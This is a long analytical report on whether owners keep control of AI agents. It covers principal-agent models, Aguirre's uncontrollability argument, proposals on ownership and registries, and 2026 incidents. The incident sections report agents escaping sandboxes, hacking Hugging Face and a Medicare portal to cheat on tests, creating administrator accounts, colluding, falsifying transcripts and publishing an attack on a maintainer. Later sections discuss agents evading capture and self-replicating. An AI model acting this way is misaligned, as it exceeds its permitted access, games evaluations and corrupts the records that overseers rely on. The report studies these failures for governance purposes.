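In their model, the principal grants this right deliberately because she expects to gain from it. An AI agent that could evade orders would put its owner in the same position without her agreement. She would legally keep formal authority, but it would no longer determine what happened.

| Manager informed (E) | Agent informed (e) | Agreement (α) | Agent decides, despite the veto | Payoff with a veto | Payoff without a veto |
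|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 25% | 70 | 65 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 90% | 77.2 | 76.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 90% | 23.05 | 19.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 48% | 59.5 | 21.5 |

The veto is worth the difference between the two payoffs, which simplifies to Ee(1 − α)B. When the agent's choices have become poor, the veto is worth 38 to a manager who is informed half the time, but only 3.8 to one informed a twentieth of the time. An owner who stops paying attention therefore loses most of the veto's value before any agent resists it.

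This understates what a veto can do against a hostile agent, because α in the model never falls below zero. Suppose instead that the agent's favourite deal would cost the firm 100. A manager who knew this could refuse every proposal she had not checked and still expect a payoff of 5. Without a veto, the firm would expect to lose about 95. The right to refuse is then very valuable even to an owner who doesn't understand the individual proposals, provided she learns in time that she should refuse them all.

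### Aguirre's case that superintelligence cannot be controlled

Aguirre argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would leave its owner with neither real authority nor a veto. His essay *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, understanding the system keeps E above zero, modifying its goals can raise α, and overriding its decisions is the veto. Boundaries and shutdown limit the damage when the other three fail.

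He gives three arguments that people could not meet these requirements. First, control sets people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, so they should expect to lose whatever constraints they begin with. Second, even if the system's goals matched its owner's perfectly, it would think so much faster and with so much more complexity and depth that control would be either impossible or meaningless. Third, companies build AI in circumstances that undermine careful control. They are racing one another, they save money by delegating more to their systems, and some systems might spread without permission.

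The essay illustrates the gap in speed with a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of her company's rate. While she sleeps for eight hours, almost 17 days pass at the company. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 435* that well-meaning employees would find ways to route decisions around her, because waiting for her would bring the company to a halt. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds the analogy quite persuasive. The chief executive is essentially an extreme case of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss, and her employees needn't be disloyal to bypass her.

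The second argument shows more about the owner's control than about her interests. With α at 1, an owner informed 5% of the time would do well, with an expected payoff of 95.25 out of 100, while making almost none of the decisions. But she would be relying on the agent's goals being right and staying right, with no good way to check. Aguirre therefore insists on separating control from alignment, and points out that governments have put enormous effort into controlling their most powerful weapons.

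A system's speed alone doesn't end its owner's authority, because the owner can set limits in advance. A daily spending limit at the bank works however quickly the purchasing agent places orders. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the value of such limits depends on whether they still constrain the system when conditions change. Aguirre's first argument gives a reason to doubt that they would, since a limit set in advance is an incomplete contract and a superior strategist will look for what it left out. The purchasing agent might never find a way round the bank's limit, but it would be rash to assume the same of a superintelligence.

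The third argument depends on how companies behave, which could change. Aguirre accepts that people might in theory control superintelligence by building formally verified systems, whose properties developers can prove mathematically, and expanding their capabilities gradually. He says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. The essay advocates no policies, unlike *Keep the Future Human*.

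Aguirre's paper concludes that the first company or country to build superintelligence would not possess it for long. This claim is about high-power systems in Salib and Goldstein's sense, so it does not show that owners of weaker systems have lost their authority. However, Aguirre expects the change to be gradual as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous.

### Shares in a company run by its AI

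An AI company's shareholders own its systems only through the company. They elect directors, who appoint executives, and the executives supervise the staff who supervise the AI. Aghion and Tirole give this kind of chain as a familiar example of formal authority without real authority: shareholders have limited control over directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A highly capable AI would add another better-informed subordinate to the bottom of the chain. The forum post *A model of the final phase* predicts that the leading AI systems will increasingly take over the management of the companies that own them.

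Company ownership is nevertheless the basis of one of the more detailed proposals for governing advanced AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies open to investors from around the world should develop AGI, under rules set by the host government. His fullest example is a single American company. Foreign governments and citizens could buy its shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and some shares would carry more votes than others. Its board would meet more often than usual and have extra resources for internal oversight. The American government could still block unsafe products or halt the development of more advanced models, but would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it.

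Bostrom relies on property because its laws and customs are old and widely respected, and may be sturdier than an institution invented for AGI. Wide shareholding would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the company's rights instead of seizing it, and might make rival states less willing to race. He acknowledges that the poor would have little influence, but his figures challenge the assumption that public ownership is more representative. He estimates that global shareholding would be less unequal than a nationalised American project, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, compared with about 0.96.

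These features mostly protect people from other people. They would do less to make the company's AI obey its board, and two of them could make that harder. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal gains less from intervening when the benefits are spread among many owners, so an investor with a thousandth of the shares has little reason to find out what the AI is doing. Large funds and an active board could partly make up for this. Bostrom also suggests spreading data centres across several countries to deter expropriation, but then no single government could switch them all off. He mentions a mechanism that would disable critical hardware remotely if enough of its keyholders agreed as a possible safeguard.

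A more basic objection is that legal ownership itself would not survive a large enough shift in power. Some people expect shares in AI companies to become claims on vast wealth, even on other galaxies. Sceptics reply that property rights are entries in records, which matter only because somebody is able and willing to enforce them. The Aztecs' claim to their gold did not stop the Spanish from taking it. An AI, or a chief executive whom an AI obeyed, might likewise ignore a document giving the board the power to remove them. Even an AI that strictly followed the law could persuade people to sign away their property. If there were many AI systems, they might respect one another's property but not people's.

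Legal title might keep its force if AI systems are trained to respect it. Companies train their models to follow written specifications, which could tell a system to obey the law and defer to the board. Changing these secretly would require the cooperation of many employees, and the most powerful people at the time would also tend to be large property owners, with an interest in preserving title. Shareholders could plausibly keep their wealth this way, but only if the training works. Some models cheat on programming tasks despite instructions not to, which is evidence that it has not fully worked so far. Title to high-power systems would therefore depend on their having been built to respect it, since title alone could not make them do so. Title can still constrain moderate-power systems, because they need banks, landlords and customers who recognise the shareholders' rights.

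### Audit, rivalry and dismissal

Owners have long known less about their businesses than their managers do, and ownership has survived. Shareholders rely on auditors to check what managers tell them, compare their managers' results with those of rival managers and companies, and can dismiss managers who do badly. A defender of ownership can fairly say that an AI that knows more than its owner poses the same kind of problem, and that owners already have ways to deal with it.

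An audit can raise E without making the owner an expert. An auditor can examine the purchasing agent's orders even if the firm has no other agent ready to replace it. But the auditor needs records that the agent cannot falsify and must be able to understand them, which gets harder as the agent's reasoning becomes more complicated. An audit may also come too late. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control, which acts before or during an operation. An audit at the end of the year is oversight. The firm can learn from it that it bought the wrong timber in March, but somebody still has to be able to change what the agent does next.

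Rivalry needs at least two independent agents. If the furniture maker asked a second model to propose timber orders, the manager could learn from the differences between the proposals without knowing the market herself. Two copies of the same model would be poor rivals, because they would probably share faults. Bostrom does not choose between his version with a single AGI company and his version with several. The single-company version loses much of the protection of rivalry, since that company could buy up its competitors. The version with several companies keeps it, though he points out that one company may then sell a harmful product because another would otherwise do so.

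Whether a firm should dismiss an agent depends most of all on whether it can replace the agent. Aghion and Tirole assume that many potential agents are competing for the job. Suppose the furniture maker's agent has α = 0.2 and the manager is informed 5% of the time, so the firm expects 23.05. If it can switch to an agent with α = 0.8, it gains 54.15, less the cost of switching. If it has no replacement, dismissing the agent leaves it with only what the manager can do alone, worth 5, so it would rationally keep a bad agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the same problem for organisations that provide essential services, which may retain the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to carry on afterwards.

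In some respects AI agents are easier to dismiss than managers. They have no employment contracts or severance pay, and a firm that keeps its purchasing records can give those records to another model. Operators of essential services could be required to keep a tested substitute. But replacement works only if the first agent cannot influence the substitute or resist its own removal. These conditions are plausible for low-power systems and much less certain for moderate-power ones. An owner could dismiss a high-power system only if the system allowed it.

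The furniture maker could also keep a manager who knows timber. If the agent is informed 95% of the time, α is 0.8, and the agent works as hard as before, raising the share of the time the manager is informed from 5% to 50% increases the firm's payoff from 77.2 to 88. If her extra time costs more than 10.8, the firm will be tempted not to pay for it. If α later falls to 0.2, the same increase in her knowledge would add 36.45 to the payoff, but she may have left by then.

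## What incidents with AI agents show about their owners' control

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a veto is of little use to an owner who doesn't know when to exercise it. OpenAI was in that position for much of the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into other organisations' computers and the company found out days or weeks later. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models, and an agent whose operator nobody could identify published an attack on a volunteer programmer.

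### Five cases

The best-documented case occurred in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and meant to isolate the test machines from the internet, but the agents got online and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, sent people to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

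OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had set by means it had not authorised.

Earlier, on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

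METR says Anthropic has reported that its agents also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks (cited in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). AP's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) counts Anthropic among the companies that have disclosed agents getting onto the internet and hacking outside websites.

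The fourth case, which involved no laboratory, began in February when an agent offered a small code change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. The maintainer Scott Shambaugh turned it down, and the agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time.

The last case came after OpenAI had tightened its security. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California's attorney general cites the episode in a lawsuit.

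| Case | Was ownership in doubt? | How long did practical control lapse? | Who has answered for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | No; OpenAI owned the models and ran them itself | At least 12 days, from 8 to 20 July, after earlier lapses from late May | OpenAI has explained itself and faces lawsuits and a federal inquiry |
| Medicare portal, June | No | Unclear for the run itself; OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice | OpenAI has explained itself, but Australia does not expect it to face consequences |
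| Anthropic's tests | No | Unclear | Anthropic has reported the incidents and faces a federal inquiry |
| Scott Shambaugh, February | Yes, because nobody could identify the operator | Perhaps not at all; the operator left the agent running for six more days | The operator apologised anonymously |
| OpenAI training run, September | No | About two hours after OpenAI detected it, by California's account | OpenAI faces California's lawsuit |

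### What the owners knew

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same kind of cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

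Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, after another alert. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, OpenAI had a veto and was poorly informed. But the principal in their model is one person, who either knows something or doesn't. Some people at OpenAI knew about the messages in May, while the leaders handling the July outage did not understand their significance. A large company can own a system and employ people who have seen it misbehave, yet still fail to inform the people who can stop it.

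The agents had also gained power over OpenAI's own computers, a problem that better internal communication alone would not have solved. By 19 July, they had administrator access to one of its research clusters, and staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI stopped the active tests soon after it began investigating. On 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

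Owners who rely on records also face the risk that agents will falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is far from a successful cover-up, but auditors can no longer assume such records are accurate.

After July, OpenAI introduced a rule that staff should respond to its most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. California alleges that in September OpenAI detected the escaping agent within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours. If so, OpenAI responded far faster than in July but more slowly than the rule would require, though it isn't clear whether the rule applied to this alert.

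In the Australian case, OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. It waited until 10 September to tell the agency responsible for the portal, in an email to a public inbox for security tips. Agency staff read the email about a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The agent's abilities may explain why it got in, but people caused the four-week delay between OpenAI's record and its email.

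### Explaining, paying and being punished

Ownership was clear in the laboratory cases, so victims and governments knew whom to ask for an explanation. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to AP. In October, it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A public interest group, eight state attorneys general and then California sued OpenAI.

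California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). No court had yet ruled on the claims.

The penalties California seeks could be small. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 alleged incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. A court could count many more violations, but the order California seeks, which would require OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance, may matter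 more than the money.

An AI agent's owner may escape punishment even when the owner is known. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent in the Australian case broke no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The Australian government now plans to make companies report such incidents and may create an offence of failing to prevent them.

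Shambaugh, by contrast, had nobody to hold responsible at first. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source projects by itself. According to The Decoder, the operator apologised and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

Shambaugh's follow-up, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, adds that the operator switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing, though each could presumably have closed an account. The operator could see all of it, or could have, and left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared. He may have been able to control the agent throughout and chosen not to, while anonymity kept other people from making him answer for that choice.

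### Pauses and a delayed launch

The developers could still stop their systems once they decided to. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted work in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet tools. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The new controls increased the computing power needed for parts of training by about 20%.

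OpenAI paused again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the decision hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI later linked the pause to the escape of 20 September. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

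Before resuming frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found several, which the company says it fixed. It says they found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. METR and Redwood had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents conceal hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

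At the end of September, OpenAI also delayed the launch of its newest model because of safety concerns, AP reported. Customers did not yet have the model, so OpenAI did not have to withdraw it.

These decisions suggest that owning an advanced AI system still gives a company some control over it. A company can stop training or withhold a release because it controls the computers and staff needed for both. But stopping an agent during a break-in also requires someone to notice in time, and in July nobody did. These powers also would not help a developer that had published the model's weights, or a company that supplied only one of the models behind an agent like the one that attacked Shambaugh.

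Pausing is expensive, and OpenAI itself decided on each pause. A developer with the same off switch might be much slower to use it if it were short of money or its rivals kept training. In the week of the September pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI could not count on its government to slow its competitors.

### An incomplete record

OpenAI ran many of these agents under unusual conditions. The agent that entered the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and a configuration error let the September agent reach the internet. In the July tests, OpenAI had deliberately reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do. When it later repeated its tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also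 estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI had improved the monitoring with hindsight. Still, the July tests do not show that a ChatGPT customer's agent is likely to attack anyone.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies whose conduct is in question. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could investigate and could remove confidential information from their findings. To analyse the large volume of material, they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also acknowledged taking care not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They took no payment, stood by their conclusions, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important except where they noted it. Hugging Face used its own records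 to reconstruct about 17,600 actions by the agents under investigation, which provided an outside check.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the published cases. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had made only 27 public. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, but one incident may have affected several of them. Its review covered billions of runs, so serious failures may be very rare, but OpenAI can count only those it found. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and outside researchers to investigate the worst.

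### Whether today's agents are still low-power

Salib and Goldstein classify today's AI systems as low-power, a category limited to systems that humans can reliably control. The July agents were on the internet for 12 days before OpenAI began to contain them, and it took nine more days to find and shut down the last version of the model. Agents got out again in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. OpenAI now accepts that current capabilities make "loss-of-control incidents" possible.

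There is a reasonable case for keeping the label. People did regain control in July and September, and OpenAI's account of the July shutdown describes no agent that prevented it. Control by people other than the owner also counts, and Hugging Face detected the break-in and cancelled stolen credentials before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Some agents refused to join the attack when they saw what the others were doing.

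But "reliably" is hard to defend for the strongest agents when they run with reduced safeguards, so they fit better at the bottom of the moderate-power band. The agent that attacked Shambaugh still looks low-power, since nothing suggests that its operator tried and failed to stop it. A model's band may also depend on its safeguards.

None of the five cases tested whether an owner can stop an agent that the owner knows is trying to keep running. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's main difficulty was finding out what they were doing. A developer could study the harder case in a sealed environment by giving an agent a reason to avoid shutdown and measuring how often staff who know about that reason can still stop it.

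## Property law for AI whose owner is missing or unclear

The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh came forward voluntarily. If he had kept quiet or lost interest, the agent could have kept running with nobody accountable for it. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Frank Fagan (2026) argues that property law already has good rules for such software. He proposes finding it a new owner, so the law would not need to create a new status for AI.

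### Earnings without an owner

One of Fagan's examples is an automated newsletter program that gathers news stories from the web, sorts them, emails them to subscribers and collects the fees. If the record of who owned it disappeared, the program would keep running, but nobody would know whom to tax. Ownership could become unclear if an owner lost track of a program, as people lose pets without tags, or if a program created another that carried no trace of its origin. An owner might also hide on purpose and have the profits paid to an anonymous cryptocurrency address.

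His other main example is a program that files tax returns for people on low incomes. If nobody can find its owner, its profits may go untaxed, and it can undercut competitors that pay tax. Services with traceable owners might then dwindle even if the untaxed program was no better.

In *The Taxman Will Eventually Come for AI Too* (2023), a Bloomberg column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, the economist Tyler Cowen describes how people could do this deliberately. Someone invests in an agent, deducts the cost as a business expense, tells the agent what to do and then renounces ownership. The agent keeps running much of the former owner's business, and the former owner pays no tax on its services. Cowen thinks renouncing ownership would be easy, especially when agents create further agents, many of which he expects to have no owner at all. He adds that the problem grows as agents become better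 at doing what people want. A person who can count on an agent's obedience has little need for legal title to it. That person gives up legal control but keeps practical control, the reverse of OpenAI's position in July.

Cowen's solution is to tax AI labour directly, with agents filing their own returns. Since agents don't enjoy leisure as people do, he sees a case for taxing their work more heavily than human work, though not so heavily that they have nothing left to invest in improving themselves. Fagan doubts that making an AI system its own taxpayer would solve the problem. The system could create untraceable agents, let them earn the money and have them secretly send it back. That is a good reason to audit a taxpaying AI, but not a reason to give up on taxing it, since governments still tax companies, which can also hide income in shell companies.

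### When somebody can trace the creator

For AI with a traceable creator, Fagan relies on accession, the doctrine that gives a new thing to the owner of something closely connected to it. For example, the owner of a cow owns its calf, and the owner of money in an account usually owns the interest.

Fagan imagines a company, Parent, Inc., that builds an AI system to find gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the system sets up its own business and sells medical software that depends on inventions it has found. Fagan thinks the law probably doesn't allow a business to exist without people in charge, but if it did, he would give the business to Parent. When two people's materials end up in one product, the law tends to favour whoever supplied the more valuable part, and Parent supplied the system that did everything else.

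Fagan admits that the analogies are loose, because a newborn calf needs its mother and a crop needs its soil, while an autonomous program may need nothing further from its creator. He also quotes the philosopher David Hume, who thought that one part of a thing might be more important because it is separate, which would favour the AI system. Fagan's case therefore depends mainly on the economic argument that a company will spend less on developing agents if it cannot keep, or must split, what they earn. No one has yet disputed the ownership of an AI system that another created unprompted, so the article can show only how judges could decide such a case.

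Suppose an accounting firm's software launches a tax-filing program without being prompted. Under the doctrine of accession, the firm owns the program and owes tax on its income. Customers with botched returns can sue the firm, and Fagan would allow courts to hold it liable even if it could not have foreseen the program. Publicly renouncing ownership presumably wouldn't help the firm as long as someone could trace the program to it.

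### Servers, clouds and decryption

If nobody can tell who created the program, Fagan would next ask where it runs. The law often gives bees and other animals with a fixed home to the landowner, and he would similarly give the program to a firm that has exclusive use of the server it runs on. In his example, a start-up's employee builds an AI system and leaves, and the system later creates another with no identifying marks. If outsiders cannot reach the server, the new system almost certainly came from inside the firm, so the firm should own it. The accounting firm would likewise own a tax-filing program that turned up on its own locked-down server, and it could cut the power even if it could not decrypt the code.

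Fagan treats large cloud hosts, which rent computing to many customers, differently. He thinks Amazon should not own a program merely because it runs on Amazon's cloud, because Amazon did nothing in particular to attract the program and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. He would instead apply first possession, the rule that gives a wild elk to the hunter who first brings it under control. The first party to gain decrypted access to the program and take custody would own it. That party might be good at decryption but bad at running a tax service, in which case it could sell the program to someone better.

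Hunters who lose the race waste their effort, although Fagan expects slower ones to drop out if they know who is faster. The hunt would also often involve breaking into a cloud account, which American law and the hosts' contracts forbid. Fagan notes that legislators and hosts could change those rules for untraceable AI. Changing them would be risky, because an ownerless program can look just like one whose owner wants privacy, and a hunter might learn the difference only after breaking in. A court could require public notice and a waiting period first, but a hidden owner could use that time to move the program.

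First possession could also discourage people from building useful systems. In Fagan's example, a system would be worth 100 and cost 91 to build. A creator who sees a 10% chance of losing it values it at 90, so doesn't build it. Fagan replies that people who lose things by accident usually thought beforehand that the chance was near zero. That is reasonable for a newsletter, but developers who have watched agents escape from OpenAI may think the chance is higher.

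### Paying for capture

Profit-seeking hunters won't pursue an AI that would cost more to capture than it would be worth to them. Fagan suggests that a government or charity could then offer a bounty. If the tax-filing program would be worth $100,000 to a new owner but cost $150,000 to decrypt, the bounty would have to exceed $50,000. He considers a bounty worthwhile if the benefits of capture exceed the cost of the bounty and of running the scheme.

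Fagan rejects the simpler option of declaring all ownerless AI state property. The declaration would give the government no control over a program until somebody captured it, and without rivals the government would have less reason to hurry. Officials could still try to capture a program themselves, and if they did so first, nobody would collect the bounty. The government could also offer tax filing itself instead of capturing the tax-filing program. The United States, he points out, already provides free filing for people with adjusted gross incomes of $79,000 or less.

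Fagan would also use bounties against malicious software, paying whoever first captured or destroyed it. This might tempt some people to release programs secretly and then collect the reward for catching them. Whoever paid the bounties would need to check where the programs came from, which is difficult because the scheme is meant for programs whose origin is unknown.

### A registry of agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes dealing with ownership before an AI agent starts work, through an independent registry similar to those governments keep for companies and vehicles. Each entry would tie an agent to an identified legal person, whose name the registrar would know but the public record would omit. An agent could not be registered if nobody could identify its owner.

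The responsible person also signs a mandate that sets out what the agent may do. The agent carries a digital credential based on the mandate, and software checks each significant act against the mandate beforehand. Other organisations can check the credential against the registry. If the agent creates helpers, their credentials derive from its own and cannot give them wider powers than the agent has.

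Credentials expire, so an agent cut off from its principal eventually loses its authority. Suppose the tax-filing program's credential lasts 24 hours and the company behind it dissolves on Monday morning. By Tuesday afternoon the program has no authority to file returns or take payments. But this works only if renewal requires action by a person or company that still exists. If a forgotten server renewed the credential automatically, the program would have no owner, like Fagan's newsletter, but its credential would still be valid.

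The program would keep running without a credential. The registry works only if others refuse to deal with unregistered agents, and Blycha and colleagues name banks, airlines and government departments among those who should. The tax agency would have to reject the returns the program files, payment companies would have to refuse to process its fees, and cloud hosts would have to turn down its rent. The program could get around the tax agency by having customers submit the finished returns themselves, and could use cryptocurrency instead of the payment companies. Doing without a computer would be harder, so refusal by hosts may matter most.

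Blycha and colleagues report that banks have already begun to block outside agents from customer accounts, and quote a former Morgan Stanley executive who blames the lack of agreed standards for verifying agents and deciding who is liable. Banks have much more to lose from dealing with the wrong agent than a small cloud host that takes payment in advance. Countries may also differ. Cowen imagined Estonia or El Salvador attracting AI labour with low taxes or none, and a country could attract unregistered agents in the same way.

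A bank or host also has to know it is dealing with an agent. California's complaint against OpenAI, as Blycha and colleagues summarise it, alleges that the company's agents used impersonation and stolen credentials to get into other organisations' systems. The proposal includes some protection against this, such as holding credentials in dedicated hardware so nobody can copy them, but it would do little if the bank thought the agent was a human customer.

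The scheme is largely untested. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations to measure how much harm it would prevent, and they have not yet written the detailed specification for how agents would present their credentials. They accept that the benefits depend on how many participants register. An early adopter would therefore bear much of the cost of checking agents while unregistered agents took their business elsewhere.

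### Whether anyone can take custody

Fagan's rules and the registry both rely on someone being able to take custody of a system or deny it what it needs. This is plausible for simple autonomous software such as the tax-filing program, which follows a routine and doesn't detect attempts to capture it. The program needs a server, a way to receive money and new tax rules every year. If hunters cannot decrypt it, the host can still close its account.

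Copies make custody harder even for simple software. An elk can be in only one place, but two people could each decrypt a copy of the program while a third copy went on filing returns. Fagan likes decrypted access as a test because a person either controls the code or doesn't, but someone who controls one copy may not control the others. A registry could ensure that an agent has only one registered owner and still not prevent several copies from running. Courts can arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach, but seizing one copy of an agent may leave others running.

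A more capable agent might also try to avoid capture. Fagan considers malicious AI that disguises itself as ordinary traffic, rewrites its code to escape detection and behaves well when the risk of discovery is high. He proposes the bounty as a solution, but attracting more hunters wouldn't necessarily help them find the AI. In July, OpenAI at first overlooked one version of its model when searching its own systems, and nothing suggests that this version was hiding. Finding a system that was hiding on a stranger's cloud, without OpenAI's records or access, would be much harder.

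There is some evidence that AI can relocate too. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 study by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. The trials therefore suggest that a model can set itself up on new computers once it gets in, but they reveal little about whether it could get into well-defended ones.

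Blycha and colleagues concede that their scheme would not stop an open-weight model from copying itself to hardware outside the registry. The scheme would still limit what the copies could buy or earn from registered organisations. That could be a serious constraint on a system that has to rent its computers, but a weaker one on a system that steals them.

These rules therefore fit low-power systems best. Banks and hosts could hinder a moderate-power system by refusing to serve it, but an attempt to capture it might fail and prompt it to move. Neither approach offers a way to hold a high-power system that resists. Both also assume that an agent is something people can own, which some writers deny.

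### Answerability without control

The rules do more to settle who answers for a system and pays its taxes than to help anyone direct or stop it.

| Rule | Who answers and pays tax | Practical control |
|---|---|---|
| Accession by the creator | The creator, who may not know the system exists | No more than the creator already had |
| Accession by the server's user | The firm that uses the machine | Strong while the system stays there, since the firm can cut the power |
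| First possession | The captor, from the moment of capture | Good over the captured copy, none over others |
| Bounty | The captor, or nobody if the system is destroyed | As with first possession, but more people have a reason to try |
| Registry | The registered person | Depends on how many others refuse unregistered agents |

The gap between ownership and control is widest for accession by the creator. A court could make the accounting firm the owner of a program on the other side of the world, and the firm would owe tax on profits it could not collect. This may still be good policy, because a firm that has to pay for whatever its software creates has a reason to keep track of it. That could bring some practical control in future cases, but it would come too late for the program already at large.

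The registry could also reduce an owner's liability. Under the common law, a principal who withdraws an agent's authority may still be bound to people who deal with the agent in good faith and don't know about the withdrawal. Blycha and colleagues want revocations to reach other organisations' systems quickly enough for those systems to refuse the agent's next act. An owner who had lost practical control could then at least limit new obligations. Legislation would determine whether a registry entry counts as notice to everyone else.

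First possession leaves a different gap, because it doesn't settle who pays for harm done before capture. If the tax-filing program had already botched 2,000 returns, its customers would still have to find the original owner to recover their losses, unless the captor had to take on the program's old debts. A captor who had to take on those debts would want a larger bounty or would leave the program alone. The government could pay the old claims, but taxpayers would then cover the debts of a business that had avoided tax.

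## Legal theories that put duties on AI conduct without making AI a person

If the tax-filing program has a named owner, its customers know whom to sue, but they could still lose. They would usually have to show that somebody broke a promise, was careless or meant to cheat them, and the owner may have done none of these things. Several legal scholars propose that courts start with what the AI agent did and work back to the people behind it. Most of their proposals give the agent no rights.

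An unwanted contract makes a good test. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent, still instructed to keep the workshop stocked at the lowest cost, emails a timber merchant and agrees to buy $25,000 of oak a month for five years. The firm normally spends $10,000 a month on timber. The contract totals $1.5 million, which would ruin the firm, and the merchant wants to enforce it.

### Reasonable care by the people behind the agent

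In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that companies could escape laws that depend on intention by handing the work to a program that has none. They suggest two remedies, both long familiar to courts. A court can presume that the program intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intentions and ask whether the conduct met an objective standard, such as reasonable care.

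Either way, the duty belongs to the people and companies that design, deploy, host or use the program. Nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of an employee. If the work requires a fiduciary, someone who must put a client's interests first, the company owes the client a fiduciary's care. If an AI agent makes a contract on a company's behalf, the company cannot object that it didn't know what the agent was doing. Ayres and Balkin say less about an agent that goes beyond its instructions, as the furniture maker's did.

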